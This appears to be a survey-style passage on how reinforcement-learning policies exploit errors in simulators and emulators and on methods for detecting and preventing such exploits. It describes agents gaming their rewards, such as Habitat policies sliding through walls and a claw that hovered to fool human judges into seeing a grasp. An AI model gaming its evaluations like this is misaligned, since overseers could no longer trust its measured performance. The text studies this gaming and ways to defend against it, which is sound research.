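Bhamidipaty and colleagues published RENEW in July 2026 for cases where nobody can collect more data. It relies on people being able to recognize impossible events even if they couldn't demonstrate the task. A person compares two short imagined movements and picks the more realistic one. If the simulator gives them probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, training treats the chance that the person picks the first as

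*p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

and adjusts the simulator to make the person's actual choices more likely. Suppose it gives a 10 percent chance that a robot stops at a wall and a 90 percent chance that it passes through. Choosing the stop then raises the first probability relative to the second. The question has to be about realism, because someone asked which movement does the task better might prefer the shortcut through the wall.

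RENEW mostly selects questions about situations where several networks' predictions differ. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers with RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, while the same number of answers about evenly chosen situations raised it to 93.2 percent. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, RENEW improved the simulator, while evenly chosen questions made it worse.

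The answers came from a program that knew the true rules, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people, who make mistakes. They also measured only prediction errors and didn't test whether policies stopped exploiting them. In a maze with 400 possible moves, 97.2 percent accuracy would leave about 11 wrong, and one missing wall can create a shortcut. Building a simulator from scratch with preferences also takes many answers. Without RENEW's selection of questions, it took about a million to match 1,000 recorded transitions.

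### Learned simulators and hand-written engines

A bug in a hand-written engine often has a cause that a programmer can name, such as the one-sided speed limit in Super Mario 64, which would stay fixed once corrected. But in the learned version of Doom, no single line of code makes a fireball disappear, because the behaviour depends on many of the memory network's parameters together.

Adding a rule by hand doesn't necessarily help. Singh tried forcing the robot's joint angles to follow from its joint speeds, a relation that holds approximately. This increased the error in predictions over about seven seconds by a factor of 2.3. Correcting the direction of gravity using an exact relation reduced the error by 3.5 percent.

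Retraining can fix some errors and introduce others elsewhere. Singh trained 18 copies of the released ANYmal D model a little further on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 then predicted movement in MuJoCo better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. But for 13 of the copies, most of the policies trained inside them no longer walked. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to cause this, and Singh doesn't know why. *VLAW* (2026), another method that corrects a video model with a robot's own attempts, mixes in the original training data so that the model doesn't adapt too closely to the new recordings.

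Singh suggests testing a retrained simulator by checking that a policy already known to work still walks in it. Across the original simulator and its 18 copies, this test was much better than short-range prediction error at ranking the simulators by how well new policies learned to walk. However, the test requires a working policy and may only measure how much each copy differs from the original.

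Learned simulators can still be the better choice. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes World-Gymnast, a system in which training inside a video model gave better results than training in conventional simulators. A hand-written engine can also simulate towels and slippery objects inaccurately, and learning from recordings may correct errors that nobody knows how to describe in code.

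## How a simulator's accuracy affects transfer to the real system

Every simulator differs from the system it represents, whether people wrote its rules or a neural network learned them. In some experiments, greater accuracy helped a simulator's results carry over to the real system, but in others a crude simulator worked as well as a detailed one, or better.

### The parts of the reality gap

The term "reality gap" refers both to the difference between a simulator and the physical system and to the loss of performance this difference causes. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) separates the two meanings because a robot can work well despite large errors in its simulator. The survey describes 18 sources of difference, most of which fall into four groups.

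| Part | What simulators often assume | What happens on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and delays | Motors deliver the requested force at once | Gears have play, commands arrive late and a drained battery weakens the motors, so fast movements become jerky or unstable |
| Contact and friction | Hard objects touch at a few points, with simple friction | Materials deform, stick and slip, so the robot drops things |
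| Sensing | Cameras and depth sensors have simple, constant noise | Noise changes with distance, light and surface, so the robot misjudges what is in front of it |
| Shape and mass | Parts are rigid, with simple shapes and known masses | Parts bend and wear out, so the robot overshoots or bumps into itself |

Real robots also tend to have safety mechanisms that their simulators leave out.

Small simulator errors can matter. A robot hand moving at one metre per second travels 2 centimetres during a 20-millisecond delay, which is enough to knock a cup over instead of grasping it.

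An ordinary inaccuracy in a simulator usually reduces a policy's performance on the real system, while a policy that exploits an error depends on it for its whole score. If a robot learned to walk on a simulated floor with slightly too much grip, it will slip more often on a real floor but can probably still walk. If it learned to move by vibrating its feet through the floor, as some simulated soft robots did, it will stay where it is. But a policy can also fail completely without having exploited an error. A robot that climbs a steep ramp in simulation may slide all the way back down a real one that is only slightly more slippery.

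### Sliding along walls

Habitat is a simulator in which virtual robots move through 3D scans of real buildings. In a 2019 contest, programs had to steer a simulated robot to a given point in a building that was new to them. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether success in Habitat predicted success on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot.

Researchers trained nine policies in the Habitat simulator, then scanned a room full of cardboard obstacles and tested every policy in both the room and its scanned copy. They used three layouts, five routes and three repeats, for a total of 405 runs on the robot, which took about 40 hours, and 405 in the simulator, which took less than a minute. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. They also measured path efficiency, which is zero for a failed run and otherwise the length of the shortest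 path divided by the length of the path taken. A robot that reaches the goal in 12.5 metres when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 0.8.

Under the contest's settings, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. One reason was that when a simulated robot drove into a wall, Habitat slid it along the wall instead of stopping it. Many game engines do the same because it makes a character easier to steer. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, so a slide around a corner counted as a shortcut through the wall. The policies learned to use these shortcuts, and some of their measured paths were shorter than the shortest possible route. On the real robot, bump sensors made it stop on contact.

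To measure how well the simulator predicted reality, Kadian and colleagues used the ordinary correlation coefficient. If policy *i* scores *x*(*i*) in the simulator and *y*(*i*) in reality, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages, it is

*r* = Σ (*x*(*i*) − *x̄*)(*y*(*i*) − *ȳ*) / √[Σ (*x*(*i*) − *x̄*)² × Σ (*y*(*i*) − *ȳ*)²]

A correlation near 1 between simulated and real scores means that policies with higher simulated scores also have higher real ones, and a correlation near 0 means that simulated scores are little help in predicting real ones. Three policies that score 60, 70 and 80 in a simulator and 30, 40 and 50 in reality have a correlation of exactly 1, although every simulated score is 30 points too high. The correlation therefore measures whether comparisons between policies carry over to the real system, but not whether the simulated scores are accurate.

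| | Contest settings | Sliding turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies ranked in the wrong order by path efficiency, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The researchers found the better settings by testing 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, each with sliding on and off. The best of these 22 combinations had no sliding and no random error. The contest settings already had no random error, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding. The new correlations are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best combination using the same nine policies and room. But turning off sliding made sense regardless of the correlations, since the real robot can't slide.

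This change improved the simulator's predictions but not the robot's navigation, because the nine policies stayed the same. Three of them had trained with sliding on. Their path efficiency in the scanned room averaged 0.77 with sliding and 0.57 without it, compared with 0.61 on the real robot. These averages suggest that the exploit inflated the scores by about a quarter but the policies still worked, which is milder than Kadian and colleagues' claim that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. The six policies trained without sliding averaged only 0.55 on the robot, but they had also trained with random movement errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding.

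### How well simulated scores predict real ones

More recent correlations between simulated and real results are often above 0.9. A benchmark in *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reached 0.96 for picking up objects, compared with results from 752 real picking tasks, and *WorldComposer* (2026) reported 0.91 over three tasks. Learned simulators can match these figures. The one in *RoboWorld* (2026) had a correlation of 0.989 with a public ranking of eight policies on real robots.

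These simulators imitate the real test closely, which seems to matter a great deal. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between real results and simulated results from a general-purpose benchmark, so policies that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. The correlation rose to 0.895 with a simulation built to match the real set-up.

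A simulator can score policies too low or too high. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones, although the simulator ranked all three policies correctly on both tasks. The learned simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tended to score policies slightly too high. For soft objects such as toys and rope, *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found that real and simulated success could rise and fall together even where the rates differed. One toy-packing policy performed best after 5,000 training iterations in both simulation and reality, and was much worse in both by 7,000.

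A high correlation between simulated and real scores is weak evidence when there are few policies. *DREAM* reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but with three policies, unrelated scores would correlate at 0.98 or higher about 6 percent of the time. The real scores are also uncertain. *PolaRiS* (2025) used 20 real runs per policy in each of six scenes. With that many runs, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time will typically be off by about 11 percentage points.

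*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that the correlation becomes unstable when policies have similar real success rates. It recommends also reporting a measure that weights ranking errors by the difference in real success rates. For each policy, the measure finds the largest such difference between it and any policy the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these values over all policies. For example, if three policies really succeed 50, 52 and 80 percent of the time, the average is 1.3 percentage points when the simulator swaps the first two and 18.7 when it swaps the last two.

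These results don't show that a simulator is safe to train in. Most of the policies in the recent tests learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they had never searched the simulator for high scores. Suppose eight such policies score 10, 20 and so on up to 80, and each gets the same score in the simulator as in reality. The correlation between simulated and real scores is then perfect. If someone trains a ninth policy in the simulator, and it finds a glitch that earns it 100 there but 0 in reality, the correlation falls to 0.31.

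### A simpler simulator that transferred better

*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by some of the wall-sliding researchers, found that leaving out most of the physics improved transfer. The team trained policies to guide four-legged robots through buildings. In the detailed version, a controller turned each command into forces at the leg joints, and the simulator computed the physics 240 times a second. The simple version left out leg movement and, once a second, moved the robot straight to where the command would take it.

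The researchers tested the policies on a real Spot robot in an office lobby, with 15 runs for each kind of training. In the table, a near-collision is any time the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle.

| Training | Success | Path efficiency | Actions per run | Near-collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed physics, Habitat | 40% | 28% | 108 | 41 |
| Detailed physics, iGibson (another simulator) | 67% | 47% | 77 | 13 |
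| Simple motion, Habitat | 100% | 83% | 26 | 3 |
| Simple motion with measured errors | 100% | 89% | 23 | 3 |

Truong and colleagues give two explanations, the first of which is speed. In one comparison, the simple simulator produced 500 million steps of experience in three days, while the detailed one produced 50 million in seven. This would be a reason to use a faster simulator even if the detailed physics were perfect.

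The second explanation is that the policies learned the quirks of the detailed physics. Policies for one smaller robot succeeded 50 percent of the time in the detailed simulator where they trained, but only 22 percent of the time in the other one, although both used versions of the same physics engine. The detailed simulation also differed from the real Spot in an important way, because the manufacturer keeps the robot's leg controller secret and the researchers had to train with a different one.

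The simple simulator was accurate about the things the policy controlled. A robot that would have hit a wall stayed where it was, so the policies couldn't learn to slide along walls. To make the simulator a little more realistic, the researchers commanded the real Spot to move at random speeds, recorded 6,000 differences between the commanded and actual speeds, and added similar errors during training. Path efficiency rose by almost 6 points, as the last row of the table shows. In the wall-sliding study, random movement errors had made predictions worse, but those errors came from an existing model of the robot that may not have matched its real movements.

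The approach depends on a robot with a good built-in controller. Truong and colleagues say that accurate simulators remain essential for learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers, because these tasks consist of controlling contact. For *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), ByteDance researchers made a detailed simulation of a five-fingered hand. They simulated its touch sensors, measured how the current in each motor relates to the force it produces, and included the play in the gears. The trained policies could then grip with a chosen force and turn objects on the real hand without further training.

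### The robotic fish

Water is much harder to simulate than an office floor because a swimming tail sheds whirlpools that later push back on it, and computing them takes too long for reinforcement learning. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues trained a soft robotic fish in MuJoCo with a fluid model that leaves out whirlpools. The force on each part of the fish depends only on how fast that part is moving at that moment.

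A tail that swings with amplitude *A* at frequency *f* reaches a speed proportional to *A* × *f*, and the simulated thrust grows with the square of that speed. The simulator therefore gives the same thrust for a 20-degree swing once a second as for a 2-degree flutter ten times a second. Policies that controlled the motor directly learned the flutter. Limiting the motor's speed didn't help, because a policy could reach the same speed with an even smaller and faster movement.

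The researchers restricted the fish's actions instead. Their policy sets six numbers that describe a smooth, repeating tail stroke with a capped frequency. They set the cap at 4 beats per second in training because they had fitted the fluid model to recordings of the real fish swimming in that range. In simulation, 97 percent of this policy's tail motion (measured by the power in its speed) fell below 4 beats per second, compared with 44 percent for a policy without the restriction.

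The trained policy then controlled the real fish in an outdoor pool without further training. The fish came within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 stationary targets, and within 20 centimetres of 13. In eight more trials, the researchers disturbed the fish, for example by prodding it with a stick, and it came within 20 centimetres of the target in seven. The researchers placed the targets by hand, so these counts don't give a general success rate. The fish missed all four targets that lay to the side and slightly behind it, because it couldn't turn tightly enough.

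The policy worked on the real robotic fish despite large mistakes in the set-up. The simulated motor responded instantly and almost rigidly, while the real one was weak and about 14 milliseconds late. The researchers had also accidentally set the real fish's maximum frequency to 6 beats per second, which made every stroke 1.5 times as fast as the policy commanded. The policy could cope because it kept adjusting its steering to the target's current position.

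Maloney and colleagues attribute the transfer to the restriction on the fish's actions. But they acknowledge that they never ran an unrestricted policy on the real fish, so they can't say whether the flutter would have failed, or whether a better fluid model would have worked too. Their comparison in simulation isn't controlled either, because the policies were trained with different fluid and motor models.

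### When realism gets in the way of learning

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues argue that an accurate simulator can still be a bad place for large humanoid robots to start learning. Their June 2026 position paper, *Too Much of a Good Thing*, came from the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin.

A reinforcement learner begins by trying random movements. On a light robot, these movements become a stutter and then small steps, so it soon learns to stand. A heavy robot needs stiffer motor control to hold itself up. If every dimension of a robot is multiplied by *c*, its mass grows as *c*³ and its limb length as *c*, so the stiffness it needs grows as *c*⁴. The maximum torque its motors can produce grows only as *c*³. In a robot twice as large, the same random movement therefore uses twice the share of the available torque. The motors keep reaching their limits, and the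 robot learns little. Lower stiffness makes learning easier, but the resulting policy doesn't work on the real robot.

Morgenstein and colleagues split training into two stages. A policy first learns to walk in a simplified simulator with no joint friction, no delays and no limits on force. Alongside it, a second network learns to predict the robot's next pose. A new policy then trains in an accurate simulator, where it earns reward for following the predicted poses. This new policy runs on the real robot, a humanoid called Apollo.

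The method still needs an accurate simulator to turn the first policy's movements into ones the real robot can perform. The paper gives no success rates and does not compare the method with ordinary training, so its evidence that realism can slow learning is stronger than its evidence that the method is the best remedy.

### Accuracy where the policy goes

These results conflict less than the titles of the papers suggest. The simulator's error on a policy is a sum over the situations the policy meets:

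*e*(*π*) = Σ *n*(*s*) *c*(*s*)

Here *n*(*s*) is how often policy *π* reaches situation *s* in the simulator, and *c*(*s*) is how many points the simulator's error there wrongly adds to the policy's score on each visit. An error in a situation the policy never reaches adds nothing. A rare glitch therefore barely affects ordinary policies, but training can raise *n*(*s*) until the policy triggers the glitch in every run.

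The wall-sliding policies went to the corners, where Habitat was inaccurate. Spot's navigation policies never controlled its legs, so leaving out the leg physics did no harm. The fish policy could make only the kind of movement that the researchers had measured. A designer can therefore improve the simulator's accuracy in the situations the policy will reach, or restrict the policy to situations the simulator already models well.

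Aljalbout and colleagues cite more direct evidence. In one study, a learned simulator that was most accurate near high-scoring situations led to better control than one that was equally accurate everywhere. In another, planning worked better with physical settings chosen for the performance they produced than with the most likely ones.

Nobody knows in advance which situations a policy will reach. A common check replays a real robot's recorded actions in the simulator and measures how far the simulated motion drifts from the real motion. This tests only the situations in the recording, and a policy may learn to leave them, as happened in the ANYmal D audit. The robot experiments also changed several things at once. The simple simulator for Spot was faster as well as less detailed, so we can't tell how much of its success came from the choice of what to simulate accurately.

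### Emulators and the original console

Emulators allow a cleaner test of accuracy, because a console is a digital machine and a list of inputs recorded in an emulator either finishes the game on the console or doesn't. Speedrunners call this test console verification. According to TASVideos, a script converts the emulator's recording into a form the console can use. A small device plugged into the controller port then supplies each input when the console reads the port. People have verified runs on machines from the Atari 2600 to the Nintendo 64.

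Many failures come from timing. Emulators usually store one input per frame, but a real game may read the controller several times in a frame or not at all. The Nintendo 64 shows the old picture again when a new one isn't ready, and most games keep reading the controller while they wait. If the emulator gets the length of the wait wrong, the device replaying the inputs on the console supplies every later input too early or too late. Super Mario 64 reads the controller only once per game update, however long the update takes, so its runs can stay in sync. TASVideos lists only two other Nintendo 64 games known to work this way.

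Differences in initial memory cause other failures. Some games take their random seed from whatever is in memory when the console powers on. An emulator starts with the same values every time, but a real console may not. Alyosha and other posters describe several such cases in *Console De-Verified*, a forum thread that collects failed runs. One player got a run to work only by first using a different cartridge to fill the memory with the right values. In a run of The Legend of Zelda: Oracle of Seasons, the hero walks over a pit in the emulator but falls into it on the console because the initial memory is different.

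Simulator errors can also make a run fail when it would succeed on the real system. In one Game Boy run, the character failed to finish the level in the emulator but finished it on the console. The cause was a rare timing case in how the console draws moving characters, and the investigation led to new tests for emulators.

Unlike the robotic fish, a recorded run can't correct for errors as it plays, so its failure on the console is weak evidence that its author exploited the emulator. If the same tricks work on the console after the author adjusts the timing, the run failed only because the emulator was inaccurate.

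The rules at TASVideos follow this distinction. Authors may not use a trick known to come from an emulator bug, but they don't have to verify their runs on a console. If a published run turns out to rely on such a bug, a slower run that avoids it takes its place. In Alyosha's thread, one poster argued that any run that fails on the console depends on faulty emulation and shouldn't count as fully valid. Another, RetroEdit, replied that the rule forbids exploiting emulator bugs and doesn't require perfect timing. A third pointed out that far more people can replay and study a run in an emulator than on a console. The rule covers only known bugs, so a trick that nobody has tried on a console may still depend on an unknown one.

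### Training on real hardware

Training on the real system removes the reality gap, but an optimizer can still find a solution that nobody wanted. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary search that connected real transistors on a circuit board to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal. Some of the successful circuits were radios that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers instead of generating their own.

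The circuits produced the output that the search rewarded, and no simulator error was involved. However, the circuits would probably have stopped working in a room without the computers.

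## Ways to detect exploits and make them unprofitable

Researchers can expose many exploits by changing something that shouldn't matter to a good policy and checking whether its score collapses. For example, moving the evolved radios to another room would have exposed them. An easier first step is to look for signs of an exploit in the original run.

### Signs in the original run

The StarCraft researchers saw only rising rewards until they watched their agents leave the battlefield. Watching a few runs catches behavior that looks absurd, including problems nobody thought to test for, but an exploit can also look like success. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated claw that was trained to grasp objects using people's judgements of short video clips. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers then added visual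 cues to help people judge depth.

A sudden jump in the score is also worth investigating, because an exploit often earns no reward until the policy executes it correctly, and then earns a lot. But ordinary learning produces jumps too, for example when an agent first opens a locked door, and some exploits raise the score gradually. An impossible score is stronger evidence that something is wrong. In the Habitat robot simulator, for example, some measured paths were shorter than the shortest possible route.

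Some errors happen too fast to see. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that placed a can correctly in a basket. In one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded the attempt as the robot's failure. Because of a bug, the physics engine PhysX calculated that the can was about 2 centimetres inside the basket's thin wall when the two weren't touching. The engine then removed the whole overlap in one step.

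A check on energy can catch such an event without knowing the cause. If *E*(*t*) is the total energy of a simulated system and *W*(*t*) is the work its motors do during a step, a correct simulator should satisfy

*E*(*t* + 1) − *E*(*t*) ≤ *W*(*t*)

apart from small rounding errors. The can weighed 10 grams, so it gained about 2.4 joules, as much as it would gain by falling 25 metres, while no part of the robot was touching it. Zhou and colleagues' program, SimuGuard, uses a simpler version of this check. It flags an object that suddenly speeds up during a contact, unless a fall or a push from the robot could explain its speed. Engineers who reviewed the can task agreed with 37 of 40 flags. On two other benchmarks, only 26 and 30 percent of the flags they checked were real errors, so people still have to review them.

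Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, check several exact relations at once, such as constant energy and fixed limb lengths. A broken relation also helps locate the fault. They planted 15 faults in simulations of a two-link pendulum, Acrobot, and a small robot arm, and the method located all 15 in noise-free data and 12 in data with slight noise.

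A simulator's ordinary errors can make a fault hard to detect with these checks. The standard Acrobot uses long steps of 0.2 seconds, and its energy drifts by about 0.4 percent. At that setting, the method couldn't locate even a 30 percent error in a limb's mass. With steps of 0.05 seconds, it located errors of 0.1 percent. It found no usable relations in Half-Cheetah, so it can't show whether the tumbling runner gained energy from errors in MuJoCo. Energy checks also miss exploits that don't add energy, such as walking through a missing wall at constant speed.

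### Replaying with a smaller time step

If a policy gains energy from errors caused by the time step, as the simulated spring did, shorter steps should lower its score. The policy should still choose actions at its original rate, because otherwise the test would change the task as well as the physics by letting the policy react faster.

Comparing the two runs movement by movement can mislead, since some systems magnify tiny differences. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael ran a simulated double pendulum in different releases of the same software. The first steps differed by at most 2 parts in 10^16, about the size of a rounding error, but the difference grew tenfold every 32 steps. At that rate, it reaches one percent after about 440 steps, even though the physics is the same. Comparing average scores over many runs is safer.

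Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by replaying a recorded run exactly until a tenth of a second before the suspicious event, then changing one setting. When they limited how fast the engine could push the can out of the basket's wall, the recorded actions succeeded in 18 of 21 runs that had failed. The same limit changed no outcome in 133 runs without a suspicious event, which suggests that it had little effect on normal contacts over such a short time. Across five tasks, a similar test turned 10 of 19 successes into failures, so the error had sometimes helped the robot, though nothing suggests that the robot had learned to rely on it.

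A smaller time step doesn't expose errors in the rules themselves. Super Mario 64's speed limit would still ignore negative speeds, and hide-and-seek agents could still push themselves along while standing on a box.

### Replaying in a second engine

Running the same scene in a second physics engine can expose errors that depend on how the first one computes contact. When Zhou and colleagues placed a can in 300 positions inside a basket, PhysX threw it out from 91 percent of them and MuJoCo from 5 percent.

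Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, tested how well whole policies work after such a change. They used five standard tasks, including balancing a pole and running, each with versions in two or three engines. For each combination of task, algorithm and engine, they trained 100 policies from different random seeds and tested each policy 100 times in every version of its task. The table gives average scores for three of the tasks.

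| Task | Trained in PyBullet: score there | Same policies in MuJoCo | Trained in MuJoCo: score there | Same policies in PyBullet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (TD3 algorithm) | 182 | 2 | 199 | 112 |
| Double pendulum (PPO) | 1,855 | 95 | 1,709 | 1,141 |
| Four-legged "ant" (SAC) | 956 | −155 | 138 | 448 |

Policies trained in MuJoCo or PyBullet often failed in the other engine. On both pendulum tasks, policies trained in MuJoCo kept more than half their score in PyBullet, while those trained in PyBullet lost nearly all of theirs in MuJoCo. Results also varied greatly between random seeds, so testing one policy is weak evidence about an algorithm.

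The study doesn't show that the failed policies were exploiting errors, because two versions of a task can differ in ways unrelated to physics. In PyBullet's ant, for example, many of the numbers describing the robot's state are placeholders. The MuJoCo-trained ants even scored higher in PyBullet, which probably means that the two scales aren't comparable. A fair test needs a control policy that is known to work. The ANYmal D audit used the makers' own policy, which could still walk in the new simulator.

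Teams that train walking robots now often test a policy in a second simulator before they put it on the robot, which they call sim-to-sim testing. Humanoid-Gym, an open-source toolkit from 2024, trains policies in NVIDIA's Isaac Gym and then tests them in MuJoCo. This costs far less than repairing a broken robot. But engineers usually build both simulations from the same description of the robot, so a wrong mass or a missing motor delay appears in both.

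### Optimizers as testers

An algorithm that exploits every glitch it finds can help game companies catch glitches before players do. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) tried this at Electronic Arts in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built a small test level and left the collision surface off one wall, so a character could walk through it. Their agent steered with ordinary game-controller inputs and earned reward for getting closer to a series of goals.

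A learning agent found a shortcut through a wall and learned to take it. A scripted agent never found the shortcut because it followed a map of the routes the designers had intended. In a similar level with five places where a character gets stuck, the researchers mapped where the learning agents ran out of time, and all five places stood out. The set-up performed about 30,000 actions a second, roughly as many as 3,000 human players.

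The two kinds of bug show up at different times in training. Early on, the agents wandered over the whole level, which is when they would be most likely to get stuck. Later they converged on the fastest route, which revealed the faulty wall but left other areas unexplored. A tester therefore needs records from all of training. A person also has to check the maps, because the agent can't recognize that passing through a wall is a bug.

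Physics engines can be tested without any game. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and checking for wrong results. The difficulty is recognizing a wrong result without knowing the right one. Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, use the fact that, without friction or chaos, two different starting states can't lead to the same final state under the same forces. Their program, PhyFu, works as follows:

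1. It simulates a valid starting state and records where everything ends up.
2. It changes the starting state slightly.
3. It uses the engine's gradients, which describe how the start affects the end, to adjust the change until the two end states match.

In a correct engine, the change should shrink to zero. If the end states match while the starting states still differ, the simulated motion is wrong. If the end states never match, the gradients are probably wrong.

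Xiao and colleagues used PhyFu to test 80,000 inputs on four engines: Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi and Stanford's Nimble. PhyFu flagged 5,932 inputs for apparent errors, including wrong positions, wrong speeds and gradients with the wrong direction or size. About 24 others crashed an engine. The total overstates the number of bugs, because one bug can affect many inputs. About 340 flagged inputs showed no clear error and may be false alarms. When the paper appeared, the researchers had traced seven bugs with the developers' help, and the developers had fixed two. Most of the flagged inputs involved gradients. Wrong gradients can misdirect training but don't change how simulated objects move.

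A bug in Nimble is more like something an optimizer could exploit. When several objects collided at once, the engine applied each push twice. This added energy but left the total momentum of free objects unchanged, because the pushes between them are equal and opposite. The paper incorrectly describes the effect as a doubling of the system's total momentum. If a ball hits an identical resting ball head-on and bounces perfectly, a double push leaves the pair with five times their original energy. An energy check would catch this bug, which a momentum check could miss.

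PhyFu also can't test friction, which matters for most walking robots. The paper considers comparing engines with one another instead, but correct engines can disagree. For example, implicit Euler removes energy from a spring and semi-implicit Euler doesn't.

### Language models as testers

Language models can recognize some bugs as well as trigger them, because they have learned, for example, that walls should be solid. *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested how well language-model agents could find 124 known bugs in 30 small games. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 60, or 48 percent. Stronger models have appeared since the paper's publication in April. However, the list of bugs started with reports from an AI testing agent. Professional testers checked those reports, but the list probably still omits many bugs that AI agents tend to miss, which would make 48 percent an overestimate.

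The agent that Maniar and Banatt built at Riot Games can finish the main quest of its test game without a walkthrough, playing unassisted for more than 45 minutes. With a small language model, the median cost was $0.69 per run, although these runs skipped the fights. When something looks wrong, the agent files a ticket describing the expected and actual behavior. After the playing agent completes a quest, a coding agent turns the run into a script that can repeat the quest in later versions of the game without a language model. The script can show that an update broke the quest, but it won't look for new shortcuts.

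The agent mostly gives commands such as "talk to this character" and reads the game's internal data. This works better for finding broken quests than for finding glitches that need an exact angle or frame, and it may miss problems that appear only on screen. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a study of bug reports at the game company NetEase found that graphical glitches were common and that tests for crashes missed them. Learning agents try millions of movements and language models can judge whether the results make sense, so the two complement each other.

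### Domain randomization

Instead of finding each error, designers can try to make errors unreliable. Domain randomization trains a policy across many versions of a simulator:

1. Draw the physical parameters at random from chosen ranges, for example friction, masses and motor delays.
2. Run the policy in that version and record its score.
3. Repeat with new draws, and adjust the policy to raise its average score over all of them.

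Suppose a robot earns 100 points by walking normally in any of 20 equally likely versions of a simulator. In one version, a contact error lets it earn 500 points by vibrating its feet, but the same movement earns nothing in the other 19.

| Policy | Score in the faulty version | Average over 20 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Always walks | 100 | 100 |
| Always vibrates | 500 | 25 |
| Tries vibrating, then walks if it doesn't work | 500 | about 120 |

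A policy trained only in the faulty version would learn to vibrate. Across all 20 versions, walking scores higher than vibrating, and the exploit would have to score more than 2,000 points in the faulty version to change that. The last row shows a weakness in the method. If the policy can tell which version it is in, it can use the exploit in the faulty one and walk in the others. Training then fails to remove the exploit, although on a real robot this policy might waste only a moment before walking.

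Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey studied an early form of this idea in 1995 with a small wheeled robot. Controllers evolved in simulation worked best on the robot when the simulator's noise was about as large as the real noise. Jakobi later proposed simulating accurately only what the behaviour should depend on, and varying everything else so much that no controller could rely on it. Sticky actions in Atari games use randomness for a similar purpose.

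In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues popularized the name "domain randomization". They trained a neural network to locate objects in simulated pictures with random colours, lighting and camera positions, and the network then worked on real camera images. Xue Bin Peng and colleagues instead varied the physics when training a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They gave the policy a memory so it could adjust to whichever version of the physics it was in.

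OpenAI combined both kinds of variation in 2018 to train a robot hand to turn a block. Learning the task took about 3 years of simulated experience without randomization and about 100 years with it. In a 2019 Rubik's Cube project, OpenAI's software automatically widened the randomization ranges as the policy improved. Simulators that run on graphics processors can now train thousands of robots at once, as Aljalbout and colleagues describe, so each simulated robot can have its own friction and masses.

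Randomization takes extra computing time and can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose a fast gait earns 130 points in 15 of the 20 versions but falls and earns nothing in the five most slippery ones. Its average is 97.5, so training favors the 100-point walk, even if the real floor has good grip. Giving the policy a memory can help, because it can then test the floor and speed up if it is safe. But the same ability lets a policy recognize the faulty version in the earlier example, and designers can't easily encourage one use without the other.

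Errors shared by every version remain profitable. If all 20 versions had the contact error, vibrating would average 500 points.

### Patches, penalties and restricted actions

Once researchers know about an exploit, they can repair the simulator, penalize the behaviour or prevent the policy from attempting it.

Fixing the cause of an exploit usually does the least damage to the task. In PhysX, a threshold in the collision code was too large for thin walls and produced the false contacts. After Zhou and colleagues reduced it, a robot-control model called LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 runs on five container tasks, up from 89. Its results on 39 other tasks barely changed. They also tried a cruder fix, limiting how fast the engine could separate objects throughout every run. This lowered the model's success rate on one task from 90 to 50 percent.

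Penalties don't require access to the engine, but they need a reliable way to recognize the behaviour. In the vibrating example, suppose a detector catches 80 percent of exploiting runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of normal ones. With a penalty of 600 points, vibrating in the faulty version earns 500 − 480 = 20 points on average and walking earns 100 − 30 = 70, so walking wins. But training now also rewards any form of vibration that the detector misses, much as the claw was rewarded for fooling its human judges. It is safer to have a second detector that is used only for checking, not for training.

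Restricting the actions can remove a whole group of exploits at once, as the cap on the robotic fish's tail strokes did, but it can also remove good solutions. Simulations of humanoids usually restart when the body drops below a set height, which saves time and makes learning easier. Dharna and colleagues describe a case where researchers removed this rule, and the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. The rule had prevented it from finding this workable way to move. Keeping the rule would still make sense for a robot that has to carry a tray.

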